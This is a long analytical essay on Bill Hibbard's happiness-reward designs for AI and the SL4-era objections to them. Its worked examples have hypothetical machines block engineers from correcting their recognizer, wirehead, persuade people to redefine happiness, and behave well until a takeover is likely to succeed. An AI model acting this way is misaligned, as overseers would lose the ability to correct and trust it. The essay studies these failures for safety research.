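This evidence suggests that people simulate events and are conscious of much of the simulation, but it doesn't establish that consciousness is the simulation. Chess programs also examine possible futures, and few people consider them conscious. Hibbard also accepted the linguist Ray Jackendoff's observation that our thoughts form unconsciously while consciousness merely observes. This fits Hibbard's theory only if unconscious processes learn from the conscious simulations, which seems to be what he had in mind.

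However, the safety argument requires only that a capable machine have a simulation model and use it for people's long-term good. Hibbard's claim that every effective solution to temporal credit assignment needs such a model was too strong. His 2014 book mentions a DeepMind program that learned to play seven Atari video games, three of them better than human experts, without a simulation model. But the delays between actions and rewards in those games are mostly short. He was probably right about consequences that take years to arrive and that a machine can't try out thousands of times.

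Getting a machine to give weight to a consequence is harder than getting it to foresee one. Suppose a machine correctly predicts that a plan will make a man happy today and equally unhappy in ten years. With a yearly discount factor of 0.5, the later unhappiness counts for about a thousandth of today's happiness, and the machine goes ahead. With a factor of 0.99, it counts for about 90%, and a slightly worse outcome in ten years would be enough to stop the plan. The prediction is the same in both cases, so intelligence alone won't make the machine farsighted, and its builders have to choose to make it so. Hibbard recognized this in 2004, when he wrote that designers should make powerful machines weight long-term happiness heavily.

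### Interests that come from serving people

Hibbard's 2002 argument that derived self-interest is safe takes up one sentence, and it rests entirely on such interests being subordinate to human ones.

Omohundro started from nearly the same observation in March 2008, at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis, and reached the opposite conclusion. He asked what a powerful chess robot would do if nobody designed it very carefully. It would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also have reasons to acquire more computers and energy, whoever they belonged to, because they would help it play better, and to protect its goal, because with a different goal it would play less chess. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), from Omohundro's website, adds that a robot that can play more chess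 by copying itself should try to do so. Omohundro expected the robot to behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", even though its builder never gave it any self-interest.

He held that this applies to almost any goal and any kind of program. Part of his argument comes from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste its money traveling in circles. A machine that can improve itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies. Once it has removed them, it will behave as if it were maximizing a single measure of value and pursue whatever helps increase it.

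All of the chess robot's interests are subordinate to chess. It would switch itself off if doing so led to more chess. An interest is therefore not safe just because it is subordinate to a goal, and its safety depends on what that goal is.

Hibbard's goal is much better than the goal of winning at chess. If a machine took over the power stations and left people in the dark, they would be unhappy, and its reward would fall. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) describes the drives as tendencies that a system acts on "unless something explicitly contradicts them", and the loss of reward when people are unhappy would contradict at least the cruder ones.

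The protection is weakest when the recognizer is wrong. Suppose a machine's recognizer counts polite smiles as happiness, and engineers want to install a corrected one. The machine predicts that without the correction, people will score 8 points a year for ten years. With it, the machine would stop producing polite smiles, and people would score only 5 points a year by the old recognizer. Blocking the engineers would make people angry and lower the total by 10 points. Ignoring discounting, the machine expects 70 points if it blocks the engineers and 50 if it doesn't, so it blocks them. It would give way only if the anger lowered the total by more than 30 points. It resists because it values protecting its goal only as a way to increase the happiness it measures.

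In 2005 Hibbard added a rule that a machine should add computing power only when its simulation model predicts that the improved accuracy will produce a net increase in human happiness. He wanted to prevent machines from improving their simulations with resources that people need.

If human happiness were the machine's only reward, the rule would be unnecessary, because the machine would already weigh its purchases this way. Hibbard needed the rule because he also rewarded the machine separately for accurate predictions. In 2002 he had described better simulations as something a machine would seek for the sake of human happiness. By 2005 the machine had a reason to seek them regardless of human happiness, and the rule was needed to limit that incentive.

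The rule covers computing power but not money, political influence or resistance to being switched off. The word "net" also allows a machine to harm some people if others gain more. And the machine judges its own compliance using its own simulation model, an arrangement that Hibbard had rejected in Asimov's laws. If the model overestimates the benefits of a larger computer, the machine will approve the purchase.

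Hibbard addressed this danger in the 2012 dialogue, arguing that any reasonable person would give the worst possible value to a future in which a machine exterminates humanity for its atoms. He reasoned that a machine with an accurate model of human values would therefore gather atoms only as far as people would want. Muehlhauser replied that a machine able to learn human values wouldn't necessarily be motivated to follow them, and that some people consider other fates worse than extinction. Hibbard acknowledged that he had no proof of a solution to the technical problem. In the 2014 book he called Omohundro's drives "unintended instrumental actions" and wrote that accurately learned human values are the key to avoiding them. This position is more cautious than the one he took in 2002 because it makes the safety of derived interests depend on learning the values accurately.

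### What remains is political

Hibbard thought that once people knew which values to build into machines, the main task was to make companies and governments do so. In his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), he called the Singularity Institute's neglect of the political process a "fundamental error". He wanted a public movement like the ones for consumer safety and arms control, but it had to act before a disaster, since very intelligent machines could dominate the debate over their own regulation. By 2005 he was also calling for international treaties and for public research money to help regulated projects outcompete illegal ones. In 2012 he still considered the political problems harder than the technical ones, and worried most about machines that serve a small, powerful group. He had good reason to worry about this, but a law that requires machines to love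 all humans needs interpretation. An inspector would have to decide whether a particular recognizer and way of combining scores amount to love, so the technical questions would remain.

The argument depends mainly on the claims that reward determines what a machine aims at and that expressed happiness is a good enough guide to what is good for people. Derived self-interest would be safe if both were true, but calling it subordinate does not make it safe if either is false. The design would be little affected if Hibbard was wrong about consciousness or judged Asimov too harshly. He supported the claim about reward with evidence from neuroscience and machine learning, but this evidence shows only that reward shapes behavior, not that it determines a machine's aims. He supported the claim about happiness with little more than his comparison with democracy, and he assumed that people would remain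 independent judges of a machine that understood them far better than they understood it.

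## The first objections, 2002 to 2003

Hibbard defended both of these claims on SL4 soon after the book came out. In December 2002 Yudkowsky argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove the reward system meant to control it. In May 2003 he argued that drugged people or tiny mannequins could supply the reward as well as happy people could.

### Deleting the reward system

The December thread had the subject line "FAI and SSSM", which stood for Friendly AI and the Standard Social Sciences Model. Yudkowsky used the second term for a discredited view that greatly underestimates how much of human psychology is innate, and he thought Hibbard held it. Hibbard replied that his ideas about selfishness and altruism came largely from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book against that view Yudkowsky was recommending to him. Hibbard also quoted a more serious objection from Yudkowsky's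 message, that a simple goal system run on reinforcement would "almost instantly short out" once it could modify itself.

His reasoning resembled Omohundro's later argument that the chess robot would protect its goal. Reinforcement changes a machine's goals, so a machine that uses its current goals to judge changes to its own program will count reinforcement as a loss and remove the part of the program that carries it out.

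Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky might be assuming a poor kind of reinforcement learning, one without a simulation model to solve the temporal credit assignment problem. Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had assumed a simulation model. The machine he had in mind could imagine actions it had never tried and judge their predicted effects, as he did when he turned a general design into new program code. He offered to call the system "flat" instead of "simple", and said that it "flash-freezes itself" as soon as it can modify itself.

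Yudkowsky was right that the simulation model doesn't help. A machine needs such a model to predict that reinforcement will change its goals, so a better model would, if anything, make the deletion happen sooner.

In a better answer the next day, Hibbard said the machine would predict how each possible change would affect its values and refrain from harmful changes, which would leave it "locked into serving human happiness". He also denied that reinforcement learning is a module a mind could do without, because no brain predicts the world perfectly.

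### Three things a machine could want

Whether the machine deletes anything depends on what it wants, and the two men had different machines in mind.

A hypothetical machine arranges evenings at a retirement home. It has learned from rewards that card games go well, but it predicts that after ten more evenings the residents will be tired of cards and will prefer music. The residents' happiness is 0.9 on an evening they welcome and 0.3 on one they don't, and the recognizer scores both correctly. The machine plans the next hundred evenings, giving later evenings the same weight as earlier ones. If it keeps learning, it will switch to music at the right time. If it deletes the part that lets scores change its goals, it will continue with cards. It would also continue with cards if it rewired the recognizer to return the maximum score of 1 every evening, because the scores would never give it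 a reason to switch.

| What the machine wants | Keep learning | Delete the learning part | Fix the score at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card evenings, its present goal | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| High scores in the future | 90 | 36 | 100 |
| Happy residents | 90 | 36 | 36 |

Yudkowsky's objection is correct for the machine that wants card evenings. Rewards gave it this goal, but it now values cards for their own sake and has no reason to keep learning. A machine that wants high scores won't delete its ability to learn, because learning raises its score, but rewiring the recognizer would raise it more. Only the machine that wants happy residents does what Hibbard expected, treating cards as a means and giving them up when they stop making residents happy.

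Hibbard was right that a machine with a fixed final goal has no reason to delete its learning, although he first gave the wrong reason. But he described his machine as one that increases its reward, then relied on it behaving like one that cares about people. The hard-wired recognizer doesn't make it care about them.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) later made the distinction precise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, which studied agents that can change their own utility function, the rule that assigns a value to each situation. They called an agent hedonistic if it judges the future by whatever rule it will have then. Such an agent does best by installing a rule that gives everything the top value of 1, which guarantees the largest possible discounted sum, 1/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor. Their example is a chess program that makes this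 change by exploiting a bug in its text interface. It then no longer needs to play well, only to prevent anyone from restoring the old rule.

Everitt and colleagues described a "realistic" agent, which foresees the effects of changing its rule and judges them by the rule it has now. If that rule rewards winning at chess, the agent leaves it alone, because a future self that was satisfied with everything would lose. They also described an agent that ignores how such changes would affect its later behavior. This agent is indifferent to the changes and might damage itself by accident.

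Hibbard had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function if its discount factor is constant, the environment can't read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict gain, which means it leaves itself alone whenever a change would make no difference. Without the strict-gain condition, Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes, whereas Hibbard had proved that at least one optimal agent makes none.

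These results from fourteen years later support Hibbard's answer of 2002, but they also extend Yudkowsky's objection to another kind of design. If the builders intend the utility function to change as the agent learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, which is the flash-freeze again. Hibbard's original design avoids this because its recognizer is fixed. But he later wanted machines to constantly relearn how to recognize human emotions, and such an agent might well prevent that.

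The proofs also don't cover an agent that leaves its goal alone but tampers with the evidence. A realistic chess program whose utility depends on the board program's report might still alter the board program so that it reports wins. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, was an early case of a program exploiting its own scoring. It invented rules of thumb and rated them by their usefulness. One rule reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program found something valuable. Lenat stopped this by putting a small part of the code where the program couldn't change it. Hibbard's hard-wired values are sealed off in much the same way. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, retold the Eurisko story and argued that sealing off the goal system works for an immature machine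 but isn't a long-term solution.

Yampolskiy (2013) surveyed the proposed remedies for wireheading, in which a machine stimulates its own reward. He concluded that the problem remained unsolved for sufficiently capable self-improving machines, even though many people expected such machines to choose not to wirehead.

### The mother who would refuse

Goertzel worried that a machine's values might drift as it redesigned itself, which was the opposite of Yudkowsky's worry. Hibbard admitted that nobody could prove they wouldn't, but told his critics to ask any sane mother whether she would modify her brain to stop loving her children.

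The mother would refuse, but she would presumably also refuse a pill that made her feel sure her children were thriving while they starved. A machine whose only goal is high scores would take that pill. The mother is more like the machine whose goal is happy residents, so her example illustrates the goal Hibbard needed but doesn't show how to build it into a machine.

A miser might also refuse an operation that would make him generous. A machine that protects its goal in this way will also protect a mistaken goal, like the machine that stops the engineers from installing the corrected recognizer.

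### If happiness is the wrong goal

Yudkowsky thought at the time that the good consists of people getting what they want, however they choose to define it, but he added that he might be wrong. He asked Hibbard what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what he really wanted, and how the design would recover from its programmers' philosophical errors.

Hibbard replied, "Getting what I want makes me happy." This is often true, but a man may want his doctor to tell him the truth about a tumor even though he knows it will make him less happy. A woman may want her grandchildren to have a house after she dies, when it can no longer make her happy. People can also feel that they have got what they wanted when they haven't. When giving people what they want and making them happy require different actions, a machine rewarded for their happiness will choose the actions that make them happy.

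Hibbard called recovering from errors a major issue for any design and referred to two sections of his book, on failures and on mental illness in machines. He also advised people to approach the point where machines could dominate public debate "slowly and carefully". This is sensible advice about timing, but it doesn't include a way to notice the error or to correct a machine that is locked into its goal.

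Yudkowsky set himself a very high standard in the 2001 book, where he wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. In May 2003 he defended this goal by saying that women and black people could not vote in the United States at the start of the twentieth century, and that later generations would almost certainly find our morals barbaric too. He therefore wanted a machine that could improve morally, rather than "a morality frozen in time".

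Hibbard thought his design would adjust if people grew more tolerant, because different things would then make them happy. He also hoped that machines would learn that tolerant people are happier and would encourage tolerance. The design can follow a change in what makes people happy, but if people conclude that something else matters more than happiness, it won't act on that conclusion unless ignoring it makes them unhappy enough to outweigh the rest of the score.

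Hibbard replied with a good criticism of the Singularity Institute's guidelines. He complained that they relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a rich company could define them to suit itself. Yudkowsky conceded that his theory was incomplete and that it was alarming not to have the full specification. In 2003, Hibbard had a definite goal, though it might be the wrong one. Yudkowsky had described well what a correct goal should be able to do, but he had no way to build one.

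### "Value hackers"

In the same month Hibbard explained how he expected a simple reward to develop into more complex values. He compared the process to a baby's love for its mother, which begins with touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As the baby learns, these simple values become connected to a detailed model of the mother and her surroundings. He expected any truly intelligent machine to build on its first values in the same way, until it had a model of long-term human happiness.

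Durant Schoon, another participant, objected on 14 May with the words "Value Hackers". He thought that values "carved in stone by a programmer" are easy to corrupt. He didn't specify who the hackers would be, but he mentioned a changing mind inside the machine and a possibly malevolent world outside it. He argued that a machine that understood why people hold their values could work those values out again if something damaged them. He also asked why the elaboration would happen at all, and why in the right way. He warned that a machine that kept to the letter of its law might invade everybody with microscopic "bliss-bots" that adjust the brain's serotonin.

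Hibbard replied two days later that values can only be derived from other values. A machine that reconstructs its values needs some value by which to judge which reconstruction is better. This is a sound answer to the idea that understanding alone could repair a machine's goals, but it doesn't make the carved values any harder to hack. The point also applies to Hibbard's own design. A machine that understands perfectly why people value freedom will not value freedom unless its original reward leads it to do so.

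Hibbard said the elaboration was the same thing as the creation of subgoals in the Singularity Institute's own theory. That admission seriously weakens his case, because a machine keeps a subgoal only while it is the best available means to its goal. Somebody who drives to work because it is quickest will take the train when a faster line opens. If family life and freedom are the machine's subgoals for producing happiness, it will drop them when it finds something that produces more happiness.

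Schoon wrote in a footnote that he saw happiness as a signal that somebody has achieved a goal, not as a goal in itself. Hibbard agreed that happiness is a signal in people, but said that observing this signal is the machine's goal. He saw this as the link between human and machine values. It also creates a problem, because a machine with this goal can try to produce the signal without the achievement.

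### Euphoride and the mannequins

Yudkowsky had challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific rule that a government could enforce to make AI safer. On 29 May Hibbard offered a draft. It covered any artifact that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second, and he guessed that N might be 10^15. Such an artifact's only initial source of reward would have to be human happiness, as measured by an algorithm that experts on human behavior had trained to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language.

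Yudkowsky answered the same day that "euphoride", his name for a euphoric drug, would satisfy this rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He later replaced the mannequins in his example with molecular smiley faces.

The drug and the mannequins exploit different weaknesses. People on euphoride may really feel wonderful. If so, the recognizer classifies them correctly, and the fault lies in choosing momentary feeling as the goal. The mannequins feel nothing, so the recognizer is wrong about them, but they are easy to make in large numbers. If the machine adds up the scores and the recognizer accepts each mannequin as a happy human, a quintillion (10^18) of them would bring more than 150 million times as much reward as six billion happy people. Averaging the scores would remove the advantage of numbers, but the machine could still gain by replacing unhappy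 people with smiling mannequins. A better goal wouldn't solve the mannequin problem unless the machine could also tell whether the goal had been met.

Hibbard replied the next day that only a primitive loop of stimulus and response would be fooled by such things. He argued that an intelligent mind would develop a model that equates happiness with a loving family, food and shelter, exercise, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He had already told Schoon that brain chemicals make people happy only in the short term, and that a machine with a good simulation model would learn this.

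### A drug that wears off and one that doesn't

This defense works against some drugs, and a small calculation shows which ones. Let a drug give a person 10 points of happiness now and 2 in every later period, after the effect has worn off and the damage begins. A good life gives 6 in every period. With the discount factor g, the totals are

$$\text{drug} = 10 + \frac{2g}{1-g}, \qquad \text{good life} = \frac{6}{1-g}.$$

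The drug and the good life tie at g = 0.5, where both come to 12. Below that, the machine hands out the drug. At g = 0.9, the good life comes to 60 and the drug to 28. Hibbard was right that a machine that looks far enough ahead will not choose a short-lived pleasure with bad consequences.

If the drug instead gives 10 in every period, its total is 10/(1 − g), which exceeds 6/(1 − g) at any discount factor. At g = 0.9, the totals are 100 and 60. At that discount factor, the drug's total would still be higher if it gave 10 in the first period and anything above about 5.6 in each later period.

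Foresight can even make matters worse. Suppose no such drug exists yet, and developing one takes ten periods of research, each of which lowers people's happiness by 1 point. A machine with g = 0.5 gives up about 2 points and gains less than 0.01, so it doesn't start the research. With g = 0.9, it gives up 6.5 points and gains 13.9, so it does.

Hibbard's claim that drugs don't make people happy in the long run was based on the drugs people had in 2003. Tolerance and addiction result from chemistry and physiology, and he expected superintelligent machines to be far better scientists than we are. A machine rewarded for long-term happiness would have a strong reason to find a drug without those drawbacks. To prevent this, its builders would have to define happiness so that permanent euphoria doesn't count. Hibbard later tried to do this by making life satisfaction the target.

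### His wife's voice

Hibbard answered the objection about mannequins differently, with an example from his marriage. "What rocks my boat is the sound of happiness in my wife's voice," he wrote. He called this a simple, grounded value, meaning one he could tie to something he hears. Yet his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

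The husband rejects the recording of his wife's voice because he cares about her, and the sound matters to him as evidence of how she is. If he valued the sound itself, the recording would do. Yudkowsky had argued in December that human altruism came from very specific evolutionary pressures on social animals that argue about each other's motives, and that reinforcement alone won't produce it in a machine. Hibbard replied that moral systems are ultimately grounded in simple emotions, which social life then modifies. Even if he was right about people, he was assuming that a machine with a very different reward would attach that reward to the person behind the voice.

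A clever machine's simulation model would correctly predict that a mannequin feels nothing and that the recognizer will still score it as happy, but only the second prediction enters the machine's reward. Three days before the euphoride message, Hibbard had written that "values and intelligence are independent", to show that a machine devoted to human happiness needn't be limited to human intelligence. If that is true, making the machine more intelligent won't change its values either.

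Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would apply to any grounded definition of values. He had a point, since a capable enough machine might find a way to fake almost any measurement. That makes the problem harder for everyone, including the Singularity Institute, but it is no reason to think that Hibbard's measure of human happiness is safe.

### Good behavior while the machine is weak

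In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that the machine would appear to work for as long as it couldn't replace people with mannequins, or as long as it calculated that it would lose the fight. He called the result "a nice, invisible, silent kill".

A machine that can't build mannequins earns the most reward by making people happy, so it does that and has no need to deceive anyone. Even an inspector who could read all its plans would find nothing wrong. Problems start when the machine acquires new abilities.

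A machine that could attempt a takeover but expects to fail has a reason to wait. Suppose it earns 6 points per period by behaving well and would earn 100 per period after a successful takeover, but people will switch it off for good if it fails. Its discount factor is 0.9. Behaving well forever is worth 60 points, and an attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth 100. But if the machine expects its chance to rise to 90% in ten periods, waiting until then is worth about 353. So it behaves well for ten periods, and during that time people who judge it by its conduct can't distinguish it from a machine that loves them.

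Hibbard quoted this objection but didn't answer it, although it affects his plans for regulation more than anything else Yudkowsky wrote that month. He wanted projects to be licensed, inspectors to work inside the design teams, and developers to move slowly toward the most powerful machines. Moving slowly helps if people can see the faults in early machines, but the waiting machine's faults wouldn't show in its behavior. An inspector might catch it by examining its reasoning, but Hibbard had argued that the only concern about a machine's reasoning should be its accuracy, and this machine reasons accurately.

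Hibbard also said he would trust a machine designed by another safe machine, and he imagined independently designed machines checking each other's designs. Under his draft regulation, however, the checkers would also be rewarded for the happiness they recognized. If their recognizers had the same fault, they could gain as much from the mannequins as the machine they were checking.

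## Revising what counts as happiness and how it is added up, 2004 to 2008

By 2004 Hibbard no longer wanted the recognizer hard-wired, which would make any fault in it permanent. In his symposium paper of that year, he proposed that machines keep relearning who is human and who is happy. In 2005 he replaced pleasure with life satisfaction as the target, and he worked until 2008 on how to combine billions of people's scores.

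### A recognizer that keeps learning

The 2004 design has two groups of learning processes. Recognition processes learn to identify humans and tell whether they are happy, and are rewarded for "agreement from the currently recognized set of humans". Behavior processes choose the machine's actions and are rewarded when people are happy by the standard the recognition processes have learned so far.

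Hibbard still thought supervised learning could produce a fixed recognizer, but he considered one that kept learning safer because the world changes, "especially under the influence of machine intelligence". In 2005 he added that technology would modify people's bodies. Suppose a man replaces his damaged face with an artificial one that shows joy by changing color. A recognizer of the 2001 type detects no smile and scores him as neutral for the rest of his life. A relearning recognizer also scores him as neutral at first, but his friends report that he is delighted, and it learns from their corrections what the color means.

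In June 2006 Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he repudiated hard-wired recognition, though he wasn't sure it would have failed. He thought a machine with a fixed recognizer might realize that people would be happier in new physical forms, and might modify itself to go on recognizing them. This seems doubtful, because such a machine would lose reward for everyone who took a form it couldn't recognize, and so would have a reason to keep people as they are. The case for dropping hard-wired recognition was therefore stronger than his explanation suggests.

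Another merit of the design is that the machine gets no direct reward for talking people into agreeing with it, because its outward behavior still earns reward only through human happiness. A mannequin would count as a happy human only if the people the machine already recognizes agreed that it was one. Yudkowsky nevertheless saw no important difference between this design and the old one.

### Agreement that the machine can change

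In the symbols used earlier for the 2001 design, the builders fixed the recognizer $R$. It now changes with time:

$$r_t = F\big(R_t(o_{1,t}), \dots, R_t(o_{N,t})\big)$$

The recognition processes keep adjusting $R_t$ to people's judgments, and those judgments depend partly on what the machine has said and done to people. The machine's actions can therefore affect its reward either by making people happier by the present standard or by changing that standard.

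Suppose a machine can earn 6 points a year by the standard people hold now. It could instead spend five years persuading them that a placid, well-fed person is a happy one. People find the campaign tiresome, so the machine earns only 5 points a year while it lasts. Afterwards placidity counts as happiness and is easy to produce, so the machine earns 9 points a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving the standard alone is worth 60 points and the campaign about 73.6.

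Nothing malfunctions in this example. The recognition processes' outputs match people's judgments before, during and after the campaign. The behavior processes run the campaign because they calculate future reward by the standard that will apply then. Builders could make them use today's standard instead, but the machine would then have an incentive to stop relearning, which would bring back Yudkowsky's flash-freeze. Hibbard gave the influence of machines as a reason to keep relearning, but that influence also makes people's agreement a poor guide.

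The phrase "currently recognized set" creates a further problem, because the members of the set decide who belongs to it. Hibbard didn't specify how to count their opinions, but a simple majority could shrink the set repeatedly. If 40 of 100 people have modified bodies, the other 60 could decide that the 40 are no longer human. Later, 31 of the 60 could decide the same about the other 29. Those 31 would then determine what happiness is, and the 69 excluded people would have no say in whether they could return. If the machine is rewarded for average happiness, excluding people who are less happy than the rest increases its reward, so it has a reason to encourage such exclusions.

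In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) dropped the phrase and referred instead to agreement with "the general human consensus". Someone still has to decide whose opinions make up that consensus. This had become harder because his new social contract required any mind more intelligent than humans to value the life satisfaction of "all other intelligent minds", including artificial ones.

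Hibbard's defense, made on 15 June 2006, was that people already agree about most classifications well enough to understand each other. He claimed only that his newer ideas were "more likely" to produce a friendly machine, since he thought nobody could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever. The argument from agreement is fairly strong when the question is whether a doll is human, but people agree much less about whether their neighbor is satisfied with her life. Today's consensus is also no evidence about what people will think after decades of conversation with a machine that knows them better than their friends do.

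### From pleasure to life satisfaction

In the 2005 paper Hibbard asked for "expression of long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure". He took the idea partly from the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who held that people find happiness by having a purpose outside their own pleasure, not by striving for pleasure.

For the psychology of happiness, Hibbard cited Ryan and Deci's *On Happiness and Human Potentials* (2001), a review of research on well-being that describes two traditions. The hedonic tradition identifies well-being with pleasure and the absence of pain, though most of its researchers include the pleasures of the mind and of reaching one's goals. The eudaimonic tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, identifies well-being with living according to one's true nature and developing one's abilities, so a person can get what he wants and enjoy it without being better off.

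Ryan and Deci reported an experiment in which people who succeeded at an activity while feeling pressured became happier but did not feel more alive and energetic. People who succeeded while feeling that they acted freely became happier and also felt more alive and energetic. Ryan and Deci connect that feeling more closely with eudaimonic well-being than with happiness. A machine that pressed everyone into successful careers could therefore make people happier without giving them something that eudaimonic psychologists consider essential.

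Hibbard wrote that the psychologists in this debate "are all looking for the causes of long-term life satisfaction", but that isn't quite what the review describes. Hedonic researchers usually measure subjective well-being, which combines life satisfaction with the presence of good moods and the absence of bad ones. The eudaimonic psychologists Carol Ryff and Burton Singer thought this measure often failed to show whether somebody was living well. Ryff and a colleague measured six other things, including autonomy, personal growth and purpose in life.

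The hedonic researcher Ed Diener and colleagues replied that such lists let experts define well-being, whereas their own research let people say what made their lives good. Hibbard had made almost the same argument for using happiness as the reward, saying that it respects people's freedom to judge their own interests. But he also needed a reason why a permanently drugged person who feels wonderful doesn't count as happy. The eudaimonic tradition offers a much better reason than the hedonic one does, and he never chose between the two.

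Life satisfaction is also hard to compare between people. A blog post, *why life satisfaction is and isnt worth* (2007), argued that people's reports may show who is doing better than whom even if they don't show whether those people's lives are going well. But it cautioned about comparing a cheerful nation with one where people like to complain however well things are going. A machine that sends help to the least satisfied would send much of it to people who like to complain.

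### Powell and the pleasure centers

Robin Lee Powell, a participant on SL4, objected to the new target in June 2006. Hibbard had just listed the conditions that a fair critic of his design should grant. Powell answered that the scenario failed immediately, because the machine could find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on.

Hibbard replied that his 2005 paper dealt with this, since there is a form of happiness other than drug-induced ecstasy. Powell had read every paragraph containing the word "happiness" and found nothing on the subject. Hibbard then said that the paper discussed the difference between hedonic and eudaimonic well-being. This overstated the paper's discussion, since the word "eudaimonic" appears only in the title of a reference, although the paper's requirement of life satisfaction was relevant. Powell still objected that pleasure centers that stay on were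 long-term life satisfaction, and that if they weren't, the machine could switch on "satisfaction centers" instead.

Hibbard then gave a better answer, which was that most people would not consider somebody in that condition satisfied with life. He said they see satisfaction in people who are physically and socially active, love someone, do meaningful work and have intelligent conversations, and that the machine would judge the same way. This answer blocks Powell's plan as long as most people agree, because the target becomes a judgment about a person's whole life, and a current in the brain can't produce the kind of life Hibbard described.

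The drawback is that other people now judge whether a person is satisfied. A hermit who has no job and sees nobody may be deeply content, but he has little that Hibbard listed, and a machine that follows the consensus might try to get him to marry. The machine could also manipulate the consensus. If it switched on the pleasure centers of 51 out of 100 people, and all 51 called themselves satisfied, a majority of the recognized humans would accept this condition as satisfaction. The machine would lose reward until it reached a majority, but a farsighted machine might accept that loss.

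Hibbard asked why the machine would do something that Powell could plainly see people wouldn't want. Powell said that he cared about what people say they want, while Hibbard's machine cared only about what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions.

That is true, but it changes the role of a refusal. Suppose a woman refuses an operation on her brain. Powell would treat her refusal as a reason not to operate, while the machine would treat it as evidence of how she feels today. If the machine operates anyway, her refusal counts only as a temporary drop in her score, perhaps from 6 to 2 for a week. Her score may then rise to 10 for good if the operation produces whatever people accept as satisfaction.

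Powell concluded that he had a rich moral system while the machine had only an instruction to make people happy, and that no patch would make that instruction sufficient. Hibbard expected a moral system to develop from the machine's sympathy for everybody, but he allowed that a machine might need other motives too.

### Eight, seven and one

A small example supports Hibbard's 2001 warning about averages. Suppose three people score 8, 7 and 1 on a happiness scale from 0 to 10, for a mean of 5.33. If the third person dies, the mean rises to 7.5, so a machine rewarded for the mean gains more than 2 points without making anyone happier.

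From 2004 on, Hibbard proposed to keep counting people after their deaths "at the maximal unhappy value", which is 0 on this scale. The death of the third person now lowers the mean from 5.33 to (8 + 7 + 0)/3 = 5, so killing no longer increases the machine's reward.

The rule protects people only to the extent that they score above 0, now or in the future. If the third person scores 0 and will never improve, the mean is 5 whether she lives or dies. If caring for her also lowers each of the other two scores by half a point, the mean is 4.67 while she lives and 5 after her death, so killing her once again raises the mean. Her family's grief might cancel that gain, but someone without a family would lack this protection. Hibbard introduced the rule in 2005 and again in 2008 for people who are inconsolably unhappy from illness, yet it protects the most unhappy of them least. Builders could fix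 this by giving the dead a value below any possible score of the living, say −5.

Natural deaths count too. If the person who scores 8 dies of old age, the mean falls from 5.33 to 2.67, and that person counts as 0 forever. A death that nobody can prevent doesn't affect the machine's choices, since it lowers the mean under every plan, but most deaths can be postponed a little. Suppose a dying woman in constant pain scores 1 and asks her doctors to stop treatment. Because no score is lower than the 0 given to the dead, the rule never scores her death above another month of pain. Unless her resentment or her family's distress would lower the mean by more than keeping her alive raises it, the machine has a reason to keep her alive against her wishes. Hibbard recognized that euthanasia was a matter of political debate and wanted a political process to settle the machines' values, but his rule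 would decide this question in advance.

### More weight for the unhappy

In 2004 Hibbard also wanted to weight unhappiness much more heavily than happiness, so that machines would focus on people who need help, as a mother does. Suppose a machine can raise either the first person's happiness from 8 to 10 or the third person's from 1 to 2. Under a plain mean, it would help the first person, who would gain 2 points rather than 1. But if 5 is neutral and each point below it counts three times, the third person's gain counts as 3 points, so the machine would help her instead.

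In 2005 he went further, citing the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. As Hibbard summarized him, they would choose as much freedom as is compatible with the freedom of others, and a distribution of wealth that makes the worst-off as well off as possible. Hibbard thought humanity's ignorance of life after superintelligence resembled the veil, and concluded that machines should "try to maximize the happiness of the least happy people".

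The rules give very different results when the third person dies:

| What the machine maximizes | All three alive | Third person dead |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the living | 5.33 | 7.5 |
| Mean, with the dead at 0 | 5.33 | 5 |
| Weighted mean of the living | −2.33 | 2.5 |
| Weighted mean, with the dead at 0 | −2.33 | −3.33 |
| Lowest score among the living | 1 | 7 |
| Lowest score, with the dead at 0 | 1 | 0 |

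If only living people are counted, giving more weight to the unhappy increases how much their deaths raise the total score. The gain is 2.17 points under the plain mean, 4.83 under the weighted mean, and 6 when only the lowest score matters. Counting the dead is therefore even more important under the last two rules than under the plain mean.

Counting the dead, however, makes every plan equally good under the lowest-score rule. After a single death the lowest score is 0, and it stays at 0 whatever the machine does for the living. Hibbard proposed the rule and the counting of the dead in the same paper, and he saw a milder form of the problem. Inconsolable people, he wrote, could distort Rawls's principle until machines "failed to serve other people at all". He wrote that this should be avoided, and hoped that no unhappiness would be inconsolable for a superintelligence. Even if that hope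 is justified, it doesn't apply to the dead, because their score is fixed by definition.

A tie-breaking rule would help. If two plans have the same lowest score, the machine compares the next lowest, and so on until it finds a difference. The dead therefore don't affect the choice when both plans contain the same number of them. But one living person whose score could be raised only very slightly, using enormous resources, would still take priority over everyone better off.

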